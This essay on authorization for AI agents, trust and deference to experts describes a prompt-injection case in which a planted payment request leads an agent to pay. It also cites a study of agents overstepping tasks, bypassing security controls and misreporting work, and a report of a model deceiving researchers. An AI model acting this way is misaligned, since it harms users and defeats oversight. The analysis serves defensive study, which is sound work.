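Permissions limit what an agent can do without asking. A *scope* is the range of operations or resources that a permission covers. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the example of allowing an agent to edit proposals but not budgets. *Attenuation* means that authority narrows each time one agent passes it to another. If an agent with access to a whole drive asks a second agent to summarise one report, it should pass on permission only to read that report. An attacker who takes over the second agent then gains very little. In high-stakes settings, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only while the immediate task lasts, with human approval where appropriate.

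Such limits are useful because software outside the model can enforce them, however badly the agent has misread its instructions. But the limits apply to operations, while users usually have a purpose in mind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, illustrates this gap with the common permission "files.read". The permission lets an agent read files but doesn't specify why the user wants them read, which documents are relevant, who may receive the contents or when the task is over.

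They describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. An attacker has planted a request for payment in one of the emails. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Proper attenuation would have prevented this payment, but it would not prevent every such mistake. An agent with permission to read files and send email could still send a confidential file to the wrong person without exceeding either permission.

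Finer scopes help up to a point. Newer standards allow a permission to describe a single transaction in detail. Some researchers try to derive permissions from the wording of the user's request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that this wording can be ambiguous. Ibrahim and Li observe that agents can come up with actions that nobody listed when setting the scope, which is also why the list of actions for Mel failed. They propose adding conditions that the system checks each time an agent acts. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it is operating inside the company's network. Permissions can then adapt to circumstances, but the agent's location doesn't show what she wanted done with her mail.

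Stewart's point about the size of domains also applies to an agent's permissions. An agent with very narrow permissions will keep getting stuck, but very wide permissions let it do damage that its user never thought to forbid.

### How delegation to agents goes wrong

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI tools. They looked for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task, even if it finishes. They excluded cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task.

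The researchers drafted categories of failure from posts they had read, used a language model to search for missing categories, and then had a model classify the whole collection. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, across 23 categories. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 95 posts. About 95% of the failures it flagged were correct, averaged across the categories, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures the humans had identified.

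About 16% of the reported failures concerned the limits of the agent's authority. In the largest group, 7.5% of all failures, the agent did work outside the task. In a related category, one user wanted only recommendations about a document, but the agent rewrote it. In another 4.2% of failures, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Needless requests for permission made up only 1.2%, so these users complained far more about agents asking too little than too much.

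Vague instructions cannot explain all of the reported failures. In 13% of them, the agent ignored something the user had explicitly told it to do. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress.

These percentages are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about striking failures than routine ones, and most of the communities were devoted to coding or to running language models. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read scenarios illustrating five of the categories, said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. How commonly participants had experienced a failure was almost uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Of the 17 people asked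 about agents giving in to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it, while only 5 of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control. These figures are rough because so few people rated each category.

Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. They rated bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without asking as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions, and people may consider a failure more serious because they would be slow to notice it. But if participants are right about what is hard to notice, some who reported no experience of a security bypass may have had one without knowing. Checking the result also provides limited reassurance, because a program can pass all its tests even if the agent disabled a safeguard while writing it. For critical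 tasks, Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the process as well as the outcome.

Developers find the same kind of fault in their own tests. In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Citing the *Journal*, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its assigned tasks. Overstepping is especially worrying in a model meant to work alone, and OpenAI had expected this one to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

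Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they would do after a failure. The most common longer-term remedy was to change the instructions, at 36% of the suggestions. People tended to propose tighter permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority, and manual checks when it had misreported its work. Those who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to rely on permissions than those who had experienced one. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the fix personally. This person still expected to delegate again, but now spells out the limits of each task and reads the changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary.

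## Trust that is partial, checked and open to withdrawal

People can delegate to an AI agent and still check its work. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can trust and check at the same time, a question that arose about people before it arose about AI.

Within the domain where a patient trusts her cardiologist, how much she trusts him can mean four things: how confident she is that he will choose the right tablet, how much she has to lose if he doesn't, how inclined she is to check his work, and how ready she is to leave him if something goes wrong.

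These can vary separately. After another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen still relied on other drivers as much as before and would have judged their goodwill the same way, but could no longer stop worrying about them. Readiness to check is also separate from readiness to leave. One patient may never question her cardiologist, yet leave him as soon as she hears about the manufacturer's fee. Another may look up every prescription for years without considering another doctor.

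People most often confuse confidence with stake. Suppose a woman hands her savings to a cousin she thinks is probably dishonest. In *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi (2008) finds it natural to say either that she has trusted him a great deal or that she has hardly trusted him at all, and distinguishes two senses of the word. In the liberal sense, people trust to the extent that they risk betrayal, so the woman has trusted her cousin a lot. In the purist's sense, which Hieronymi defends, people trust only to the extent that they believe, in a trusting way, that the other person will come through.

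Hieronymi supports the purist with a story about a secret. I tell you the secret, and you pass it on. In one version I had no doubts about you. In the other I had doubts but told you anyway, because I think friends should trust one another. The secret and the wrong are the same in both, but the betrayal seems worse in the first version, where you have also broken my faith in you. Hieronymi accepts that the importance of a secret affects how bad the betrayal is, but denies that it measures how much I trusted you.

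### The case against checking

The argument that checking rules out trust has two premises: trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to them, and monitoring someone removes that vulnerability. If both are true, a person who relies on someone while monitoring them does not trust them.

Baier's definition of trust as accepted vulnerability supports the first premise. So does the economist Partha Dasgupta's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that trust matters before one can monitor what others do. The conclusion also fits a common reaction to an example that Gordon's *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (2022) takes from earlier writers. If a parent watches the babysitter through a remote video feed, most of us would say the parent doesn't trust the babysitter.

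The second premise is too strong, though. A parent watching from a restaurant can see the babysitter drop the child but can't catch the child. Monitoring usually reduces vulnerability without removing it, so the argument shows at most that monitoring reduces trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests only that, past a certain threshold, people may trust someone less the more they monitor them.

Gordon distinguishes two claims that writers on trust tend to merge. The strong claim is that if you monitor someone's performance of a task, you are for that reason not trusting them with it at that moment. The moderate claim is that monitoring gradually weakens trust. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy before. Gordon counts this as support for the strong claim, but it seems to fit the moderate one at least as well.

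Keren's *Trust and Belief* offers a better argument for the strong claim. It holds that people who trust someone see themselves as having a reason *not* to take precautions against being let down, and that they have this reason because they believe the person is trustworthy. If a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a full till and switches on the security camera just in case, she may sincerely believe that he is honest, but on this account she does not trust him not to steal. The same would be true if the camera turned out to be broken, because the argument does not depend on how much risk the monitoring removes.

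Her purpose matters. If she wants the recording for training new staff, the employee has no complaint. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to switch the camera on, she has taken no precaution, but she hasn't trusted him either. Gordon makes a similar point about a person who can't help seeing a relative carry out a task. The watching harms trust only if it comes from suspicion.

Nguyen describes trusting someone to do something as an attitude of not questioning that they will do it. This attitude has two layers, a disposition to accept that they will and a disposition to turn aside questions about that acceptance. Novice climbers often know that modern ropes practically never break but still can't stop thinking about the rope. One training method has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. They had good evidence from the start,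 but on Nguyen's account they trust the rope only when they stop thinking about it. Nguyen presents this as one of several forms of trust, so the account can't show that checking is incompatible with every form.

### Earlier, occasional and second-hand checks

These arguments are compatible with checking a source *before* trusting it. Nguyen says explicitly that people may question a source at length and then decide to trust it.

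Gordon goes further and argues that checking can produce trust. In her main example, Alice discovers that Sam has had an affair and agrees to give the relationship another chance. Sam's promises now do little to reassure her, so she needs to see for herself that the affair is over. Therapists who work with such couples often support open access to phones, kept receipts and video calls from wherever the unfaithful partner is. They also advise the couple to reduce the checks over time, which one therapist calls "lengthening the string". Gordon concludes that monitoring is plausibly indispensable to rebuilding trust. Her evidence, clinical advice and case studies, supports the weaker claim that monitoring can help.

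Even if monitoring did rebuild Alice's trust, the strong claim could still be true, because the affair may have destroyed her trust and it may have come back only as the checks stopped. Gordon prefers to say that Alice still trusts Sam a little, which is partly why she stays, and so trusts and monitors him at once. Gordon suggests that Alice differs from the parent with the video feed because she also aims to restore trust. I doubt that this is enough, since a parent who installed the camera hoping to trust the babysitter by the summer would still not trust her tonight. It is simpler to say that Alice partly trusts Sam, and that the checks make up for the trust she lacks.

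Occasional checks are easier to reconcile with trust. Nguyen imagines trusting a friend about all film trivia and then finding good reason to think the friend is wrong about the cast of one film. Questioning that claim leaves the general disposition to trust the friend intact. Random spot checks are harder to reconcile with trust, since no evidence prompts them. A yearly one might leave the disposition Nguyen describes intact, but Keren would still count it as a precaution. He can say that it slightly reduces trust, because he thinks how much people trust depends partly on how strong a reason they see against taking precautions and how far they act on that reason.

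Someone else may also do the checking. If the hospital audits the cardiologist's work, the patient can take his advice without checking it herself. To find out how much she trusts *him*, she could ask what she would do if the audits stopped. If she would start looking up his prescriptions, she was partly trusting the auditors.

### A second opinion and a checklist

Suppose the cardiologist recommends a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, and the patient asks another cardiologist whether she needs one. She is guarding against the chance that the first is wrong, so on Keren's account she does not fully trust him on this point. She may still trust him to give his honest opinion and to put the stent in carefully. If the second cardiologist agrees with him, she can then trust his recommendation and stop asking questions.

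Keren uses two cases to show when a second opinion is worth having. Reina and Rebecca each examine a patient, reach a tentative diagnosis and then compare notes. If they agree, each gains some evidence for the diagnosis. Tim and Tom each adopt a diagnosis only because the other holds it, so neither has any evidence for it. A second cardiologist must therefore examine the patient's heart independently, because trusting the first one's diagnosis would spoil the check.

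A surgical checklist is a different kind of precaution. Before the first cut, the team stops to confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the side of the body. They do this for every surgeon, so the one operating has no reason to take it as a judgment of her. Although the check is meant to reduce risk, it is hard to believe that her colleagues trust her less because of it.

The vulnerability argument fails here because the checklist mainly catches slips. A surgeon who operates needlessly for the fee could pass every item, so the patient remains almost as exposed to betrayal as before. Keren would have to say that the team does not fully trust the surgeon to remember the correct side. Perhaps nobody deserves full trust about that at the end of a long shift, and the team still leaves the surgery itself to her.

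### Lending the car

Parents who lend a teenager the car in the hope of making her more responsible are acting on a reason other than confidence in her. Hieronymi argues that the more people must rely on the usefulness or importance of trusting to justify what they do, the less they trust.

Hieronymi's model is an exercise from drama classes in which one person falls backwards and the others catch her. Someone who believes the others will catch her has full trust in them. Someone who isn't sure, but falls because it will be good for the group, only *entrusts* herself to them. Hieronymi also imagines a friend who turns up for dinner and learns that you doubted he would come but decided to go to the restaurant anyway. Your doubt would probably bother him more than your decision would impress him.

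Another argument comes from trusting what people say. When a friend accused of something says she is innocent, she wants you to believe her. You can give her the benefit of the doubt because friendship requires it, but you can't believe her for that reason, because what friendship requires has no bearing on whether she is innocent.

According to Carter, accounts of trust tend either to exclude therapeutic trust or to become very thin to include it. Hieronymi's two senses of trust can avoid this choice. The parents trust their daughter a good deal in the liberal sense, because they have risked the car and perhaps her safety, but in the purist's sense they trust her only as far as they believe she will drive carefully.

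Keren doubts that the parents have no such belief. If they expect their trust to lead her to behave better, they already credit her with some goodwill and some responsiveness to being relied on, which amounts to thinking her somewhat trustworthy. If they have grave doubts, he suspects they are only acting as if they trusted her. He compares them to a wife who, after counselling, behaves exactly as a trusting wife would and even feels optimistic about her faithful husband, but still thinks her old suspicions are justified. If her husband found out, he could fairly complain that she doesn't trust him.

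Keren's point also makes Hieronymi's two kinds of reason harder to separate. If the loan makes the daughter drive more carefully tonight, its usefulness is also evidence that she will drive carefully. Hieronymi's claim applies more clearly to the longer-term benefit the parents hope for, that their daughter will be a responsible adult in ten years.

Suppose the parents track the car. They are about as confident as before and have about as much at stake, but they are checking more. Some writers on therapeutic trust would object that tracking removes the vulnerability meant to make the daughter more trustworthy. That objection seems right if the tracker is secret. But a tracker that she has agreed to, and that her parents remove after a month of safe driving, looks more like Alice's checks on Sam.

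### When trust should give way

Trust resists counter-evidence. In one of Keren's examples, a couple at a show know that their child has been crying at home, but they dismiss the worry because they know they can trust the babysitter. That may be sensible once, but if trust always gave people a reason to ignore bad news, they could never find out that their trust was misplaced.

Nguyen avoids this result by holding that ordinary doubts don't disturb the unquestioning attitude but significantly stronger reasons do. On Keren's account, the reason for ignoring evidence comes from the belief that the babysitter is trustworthy, so information that destroys this belief, which philosophers call a defeater, also removes the reason. Neither account sets an exact threshold, and a sensible one would surely depend on what is at stake. A report that Johnny has a fever should send his parents home sooner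 than a report that he is up past his bedtime.

In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter argues that the best kind of trust includes skill at noticing when to reconsider. Someone who trusts well without this skill is like a basketball player who scores from within his range but doesn't know where it ends, and could easily have shot from too far out. People with the best kind of trust know the limits of their own ability to trust well and are guided by that knowledge. The patient might ask, for example, whether her cardiologist stands to gain unusually much by misleading her. She would then be monitoring her own trust, which is different from checking his work. She doesn't have to consider every possible disaster, just as Carter thinks a lender may assume that the world's online banking systems won't crash.

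### What non-absolute trust can mean

A patient can reasonably have limited trust in her cardiologist. She might trust him fully about tablets but hardly at all about stents. She might trust him to a degree about stents, and check his advice in proportion to her doubts. Or she might never check, but be ready to leave if she learned something serious enough.

It is harder to make sense of trusting him *fully* to be right about the stent while checking, as a precaution, whether he is. Keren's account rules this out, and so does Nguyen's if the checking is habitual. Hawley's account seems to allow it, because the patient can rely on his commitment to advise her well and still ask someone else. But even on Keren's or Nguyen's account, a patient who says "I trust you, but I'd like a second opinion" need not be contradicting herself, because she may mean that she trusts his honesty and his skill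 at the procedure but is less sure of his judgement about this artery.

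## Deferring to an expert: replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Suppose a patient has felt dizzy for a fortnight and blames her new tablets, because the dizziness began the week she started them. Her cardiologist examines her and says the tablets are not the cause. She defers to him if she adopts his judgement because it is his. On the *pre-emption* view, his judgement should replace her own reason for blaming the tablets. On the *total evidence* view, his judgement is one very strong reason, which she should weigh together with the timing of the dizziness and anything else she knows.

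The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory of pre-emption to explain how anyone could have the right to give orders, and others later applied it to belief.

### Raz on authority

Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, explains Raz's theory of authority by contrasting orders with requests. If I ask you to help carry my groceries, I expect you to weigh my request against your other reasons. When Mary orders her son Patrick to wash the dishes, she wants her order to replace reasons such as the appeal of a game of tennis, not to be weighed against them. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an *exclusionary* reason. Patrick can still think about tennis, as long as it doesn't affect what he does.

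Raz's account has three theses. According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive excludes some of those reasons and takes their place. According to the normal justification thesis, the usual test of whether someone has legitimate authority over you is whether you are likely to do better, by the reasons that apply to you, when you accept their directives as binding than when you try to follow those reasons directly.

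Hershovitz applies the test to medical cases. Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine. He has reason to take whatever drug will best help him recover, and he is more likely to take it if he follows the instructions of Eboo, a doctor. Eboo therefore has authority over Andy about medicines. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor, and his mother likes to hand out folk remedies. She has no such authority over him. But Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness, because Dave may be too worried about himself to judge well.

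On this test, authority is piecemeal, since a person or body can have it over only some people and on only some subjects. Raz gives the example of a pharmacologist in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) explains that if she is deciding whether to take an illegal drug for a rare condition, she would do better to think the matter through than to follow the law, because she knows so much about which drugs are safe. On other subjects she should defer to the law like anyone else. Raz also gives the example of a villager who has lived beside a river all his life and may not be subject to the government's authority about navigating it.

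The patient's trust in her cardiologist can be limited in the same way. He has authority over her on heart tablets, probably little over another cardiologist on the same subject, and none over anyone on savings.

### From orders to beliefs

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended this account to belief. An epistemic authority is someone far better placed than I am to reach the truth in some domain, and able to help me reach it. On her version of the normal justification thesis, I should accept another person's authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a belief that survives my own careful reflection by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. My reason for the belief doesn't depend on its content. If the cardiologist had blamed the tablets, the patient would have had just as good a reason to blame them.

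Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense, which makes pre-emption look less servile than it sounds. Someone who guesses that it is 15 degrees outside and then reads 11 on a good thermometer usually accepts 11 rather than a figure in between.

The main argument for pre-emption, which means replacing your own reasons with an authority's verdict, is based on track records. Lange (2025) sets it out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* before applying the debate to AI systems. If an authority reliably outperforms you, pre-emption is your best route to a correct view. Weighing your own reasons against the verdict risks making you less accurate, because your less reliable judgement would sometimes overrule the authority's.

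Raz's second argument was that if an authority has already taken your reasons into account, and you then add them to its directive, you count them twice. The same applies to belief. The cardiologist presumably asked when the dizziness began. If he allowed for the timing and still ruled out the tablets as the cause, the patient should not trust his verdict less because of the timing.

Both arguments give a layperson good reason not to overrule an expert on a hunch, but neither shows that she has to discard her own reasons. A patient could keep hers, give them very little weight, and still follow the cardiologist every time.

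### Objections to pre-emption

Authorities make mistakes, and a layperson sometimes has a relevant fact that the authority lacks. For example, a patient may not have told her cardiologist that she has been taking her sister's sleeping pills. If she disregards everything she knows once the cardiologist gives an opinion, she could end up further from the truth than if she had thought it through herself.

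Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption can trap people in corrupt communities. Someone who grows up in a sect learns to regard its leader as an authority. If she drops her own reasons whenever he speaks, she loses what might have shown her he was wrong. Lackey later extended the objection to predatory experts. Suppose a doctor tells a young patient that an examination she finds degrading is a normal treatment. Her feeling that something is wrong may be her only protection against him, and pre-emption would require her to set it aside.

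This objection is serious, but it also applies in part to the total evidence view. Almost everything the sect member has heard about the world may have come from the sect, so she may still side with the leader even if she weighs all her evidence carefully.

Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that Zagzebski's approach gives especially bad results when the layperson and the authority agree. Suppose a patient has read up on her condition and concluded, for good reasons, that she should avoid grapefruit. Her cardiologist then says the same. On Zagzebski's view, she should replace her reasons with the fact that he believes it. Nobody has challenged those reasons, and they helped her understand her treatment, so it is hard to see what she gains by giving them up.

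Katherine Dormandy objects that when a person has several good reasons for a belief but holds it because of only one, the belief is usually less well justified than if it rested on all of them. If the patient believes she should avoid grapefruit only because the cardiologist said so, she will have nothing left to support the belief once he is discredited. A defender of pre-emption might answer that she could then go back to her old reasons, but this assumes that she still remembers them and why they were good.

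Lackey, Jäger and Dormandy all favour some form of the total evidence view. In Lange's wording, the authority's testimony is a "contributory reason" with significant weight, which people should combine with their own reasons. The view leaves open how much weight the testimony should get and whether laypeople have any duty to believe experts. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what positive duties might remain if pre-emption is false.

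### Pre-emption as a kind of defeat

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a revised version of pre-emption that doesn't depend on Zagzebski's argument. They start from the familiar idea of a defeater. If you see a wall that looks red and then learn that a red light is shining on it, you stop using its appearance as evidence, rather than keeping it as a weak reason to weigh against the news about the light. They call such defeaters *source-sensitive* because they bear on how credible the source of your evidence is. They argue that when a layperson learns that a far more competent person has judged a question, she gets a defeater of this kind for her own assessment of the evidence and should stop relying on it.

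This version also lets Constantin and Grundmann answer the charge of blind trust. Pre-emption applies only while the layperson has good reason to regard someone as an authority, and evidence against that person's honesty or competence can remove that reason. So when the young patient learns from a friend that other doctors do nothing of the kind, she may use this as a reason to stop treating the doctor as an authority. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument, along with a narrower pre-emption thesis on which laypeople may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases.

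The answer works best when the evidence against the expert is separate from the question he has answered, but often it isn't. The young patient's sense that the examination is wrong is a reason to doubt both what the doctor says about it and the doctor himself. Under pre-emption, she should set it aside when judging the examination but may use it when judging the doctor. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) accepts pre-emption but acknowledges a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority.

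The comparison with the red light is also open to question. A wall's appearance under red light is almost no evidence of its colour, but a layperson's judgement may be much worse than an expert's and still be better than chance. The existence of a better judgement does not by itself make the layperson's useless.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps show how much this matters. Suppose the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the start. An expert gets such questions right 95% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, so the layperson is no more or less likely to be wrong when the expert is.

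Out of 1,000 such questions, we should expect both to be right on 570 (0.95 × 0.60), both to be wrong on 20 (0.05 × 0.40), only the expert to be right on 380, and only the layperson to be right on 30. They agree on 590 questions, and their shared answer is right on 570 of those, or 96.6%. They disagree on 410, and the expert is right on 380 of those, or 92.7%.

The layperson should therefore give the expert's answer every time, whichever view is correct. The track-record argument is right about this. If she followed her own opinion in a random fifth of their disagreements, she would gain about 6 correct answers and lose about 76, and her overall score would fall from 95% to 88%. But the total evidence view doesn't recommend following her own opinion in those cases either.

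The two views differ in how confident she should be that the expert is right. If she ignores her own opinion, she should be 95% confident every time. If she uses it, she should be 96.6% confident when the expert agrees with her and 92.7% confident when he does not. Using her opinion makes her confidence slightly more accurate. The average squared gap between her confidence and the truth, a common score for forecasts, falls from 0.0475 to about 0.0471. That difference is too small to notice for most purposes, but using her opinion could change her decision if she wanted, say, at least 94% confidence before agreeing to a risky treatment. She would then go ahead only when her opinion matched the expert's.

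Pre-emption loses more information when the layperson is almost as reliable as the expert. If the expert were right 61% of the time and the layperson still 60%, an answer they agreed on would be right about 70% of the time. A layperson who discarded her own opinion would be only 61% confident in it. So it makes sense that defenders of pre-emption reserve it for deferring to people who are *far* better placed.

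Outside his field, the expert may be no better than other people. Suppose he is right 55% of the time on questions about investments and the layperson is still right 60% of the time. They will disagree on 490 questions in 1,000, and she will be right on 270 of those, or 55.1%, so her answer is now more likely to be right than his. On the total evidence view, his opinion still has some value, because when they agree, their answer is right 64.7% of the time.

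### When they make the same mistakes

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong. The patient and the cardiologist may both rely on the same faulty test result, or she may have got her opinion from a leaflet he wrote. The figures then change, even though he is still right 95% of the time and she 60%.

| How her errors relate to his | When they agree, both are right | When they disagree, he is right |
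|---|---|---|
| Independent | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| She is always right when he is wrong | 100% | 88.9% |
| She is as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right | 95% | 95% |
| She is always wrong when he is wrong | 92.3% | 100% |

In the last row, agreement *lowers* her confidence because she repeats every mistake he makes. All 50 of his mistakes are therefore among the 650 questions where they agree.

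In the third row, her own opinion adds no information once she has heard his. She should be 95% confident whether or not he agrees with her, as pre-emption implies. The row is a numerical example of the double-counting argument, which says that if he has already taken account of everything she knows, and weighed it better, she gains nothing by adding her own view. A supporter of the total evidence view can accept this, because the proper weight for a reason is sometimes zero. But the weight then depends on how her errors are related to his, which patients rarely know. A patient who wrongly assumed that the errors were independent would treat his agreement with her as extra support when it is not.

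In every row, the expert is more likely to be right when the two disagree. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Over 1,000 questions, the expert is right 950 times and the non-expert 600 times, so the expert must be right in 350 more of their disagreements than the non-expert, however their errors are related.

The arithmetic measures accuracy, so it doesn't answer Dormandy's and Jäger's objections, which concern what a belief is based on and whether the believer understands it. It assumes that the expert says what he thinks, so it doesn't help against Lackey's predator. Someone also has to supply the 95% figure it relies on.

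### What the layperson happens to know

A layperson who is right 60% of the time on average may be almost certain about one question. If an expert is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of his answer. To outweigh it, she needs independent evidence that favours her own answer by more than 19 to 1. She might have such evidence if, for example, she finds that the pharmacy gave her tablets of twice the strength her doctor prescribed. She would then have an excellent reason to blame the tablets, even if he had ruled them out.

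Lange lists four situations in which someone should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system, and all four apply equally to a human expert. The question may lie outside the expert's domain, the expert may show signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority may disagree, or the layperson may have reasons that the expert plausibly did not consider. The patient here is in the fourth situation. She would be wise to call the cardiologist before she changes anything, so that he can take the new fact into account and she can defer to him again.

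Quigley thinks cases like this are a serious problem for Raz's view. Raz exempts people from authority in the areas where they are experts, but people can also spot an authority's mistake because they happen to have special information. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise". In one example, a government reasonably restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman has a relative a few streets away, across the district boundary, who is ill and suffering without proper care. The woman has no special knowledge of pandemics, but she seems right to cross. In another example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised early in the Covid-19 outbreak that masks were useful only to medical staff and to people who knew or strongly suspected that they were infected. Quigley uses this to show that an authority's position can be internally inconsistent, and that people can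 notice this without being experts.

If accidental expertise can turn up anywhere, nobody can define an authority's domain in advance. People would have to consider case by case whether the authority's directive binds them, which Raz's exclusionary reasons were supposed to make unnecessary. Hershovitz mentions Raz's view that clearly mistaken orders may fail to exclude anything, but the boundary between districts isn't a clear mistake, since the government had to put it somewhere.

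Quigley proposes replacing exclusionary reasons with a *habit* of obedience. A person with this habit obeys automatically until something serious enough makes them stop and think. This is close to the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes as trust. It fits a patient who normally takes the tablets as instructed but checks when the box looks different.

The objection is weaker against doctors than against governments. Laws have to be simple enough for everyone to follow, so they are bound to fit some cases badly, whereas a cardiologist can adjust advice to one patient. Even so, being an expert in cardiology doesn't guarantee authority on every question in the field. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that authority is more fine-grained than expertise, because it depends on how well founded the expert's belief is on the particular question. A cardiologist who answers off the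 top of his head may not yet be an authority on that question, even though he is still an expert.

### Decisions that belong to the patient

So far, the limits on deference have come from what the expert doesn't know. *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006) describes another kind. It adds an independence condition to the normal justification thesis: an authority's directives bind people only on matters where it is more important to get the decision right than to make it for themselves. Most people would think a woman should choose her own husband, even if a matchmaker had an excellent record and might well choose someone who would make her happier.

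Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient, "You need a stent." He is reporting that an artery is narrow and predicting that a stent would relieve her chest pain, at a small risk of a stroke. He is also judging that the relief is worth the risk. She can defer to him entirely on the narrowing and the prediction and still decide for herself whether the risk is worth taking. This division of authority is the main idea behind informed consent, in which the doctor supplies the facts and the patient decides what to do.

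There are two different arguments for letting the patient decide. One is that she knows best. A 2016 Econlib post quotes its author's claim that the US Food and Drug Administration may know about drug safety, but that "you are the expert" on your own trade-offs between risks and the agency's scientists are amateurs. If so, the patient is like Raz's pharmacologist, and the decision is hers because she is the more competent judge of what matters to her.

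The post also reports a comment by Thomas Hutcheson, who had read the claim on another blog, Cafe Hayek. Hutcheson agreed with it but asked what followed from it. He had almost no information about the risks of millions of drugs, so he could not act on his own preferences about risk and was happy to delegate much of the work to the agency. His argument is weaker in the case of the patient deciding about a stent, because she faces one choice and her cardiologist can explain it to her.

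The other argument is the independence condition. Suppose the patient's husband has watched her regret cautious decisions for 30 years, and can predict better than she can whether she will be glad of an operation a year later. If the decision were hers only because she knows best, he should now make it. Most people would say that he may tell her what he thinks, perhaps forcefully, but may not consent on her behalf. Hershovitz makes a similar point about politics. People judge a doctor by results and do not much care how the doctor became an expert, but they want a say in government even when others would govern well, partly because they value organising their own lives. In that respect, the decision to have an operation is more like a political question than a medical one.

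She can also let the doctor decide. Many patients ask "What would you do, doctor?" and then do it. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, observes that when people follow a doctor's advice they let the doctor decide for them, although nobody has commanded or obeyed. This seems compatible with the independence condition if the patient chose to hand over the decision and could take it back. It is much less compatible if the doctor assumed from the start that the decision was his and presented the stent as though it followed from the scan.

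### Moral deference

Some philosophers doubt that adults should defer to others on moral questions, even to people who are more likely to be right. Their doubt is about *pure* moral deference, where two people agree on the facts and one simply accepts the other's moral judgement. If a vet tells you that fish feel pain and you conclude that you should give up fishing, you have deferred to the vet about a fact but made the moral judgement yourself.

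In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. Eleanor realises that it raises moral questions, but instead of thinking about them she asks a friend whose judgement she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that it is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she couldn't explain it to anyone or work out whether the same goes for leather shoes. Hills thinks understanding matters because people should do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and that this gives anyone capable of thinking the question through a strong reason not to defer.

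Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) focuses more on why moral deference seems strange. Nobody minds if you take an umbrella because the forecaster said so, but people are uneasy about someone who holds a moral view only because a friend holds it. If there are moral facts, and some people know more of them than others, it is puzzling that deferring about morality should seem worse than deferring about the weather. Part of the explanation may be that we can check forecasts against the weather but have no independent record of the moral facts to check a supposed expert against. Hershovitz likewise remarks that experts are harder to identify in moral and political matters than in medicine or music. But this would only make moral experts hard to find, and deferring would still be perfectly sensible for anyone who had found one.

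David Enoch takes the other side in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), with an argument about risk. Suppose you have to decide whether to support a war, and you know that a friend has judged past wars better than you have. If you rely on your own judgement anyway, you are more likely to support an unjust war, and you expose other people to that greater risk so that your decision can rest on reasons you understand. Enoch grants that something is missing when a person has to defer, but he doesn't think this excuses doing something worse.

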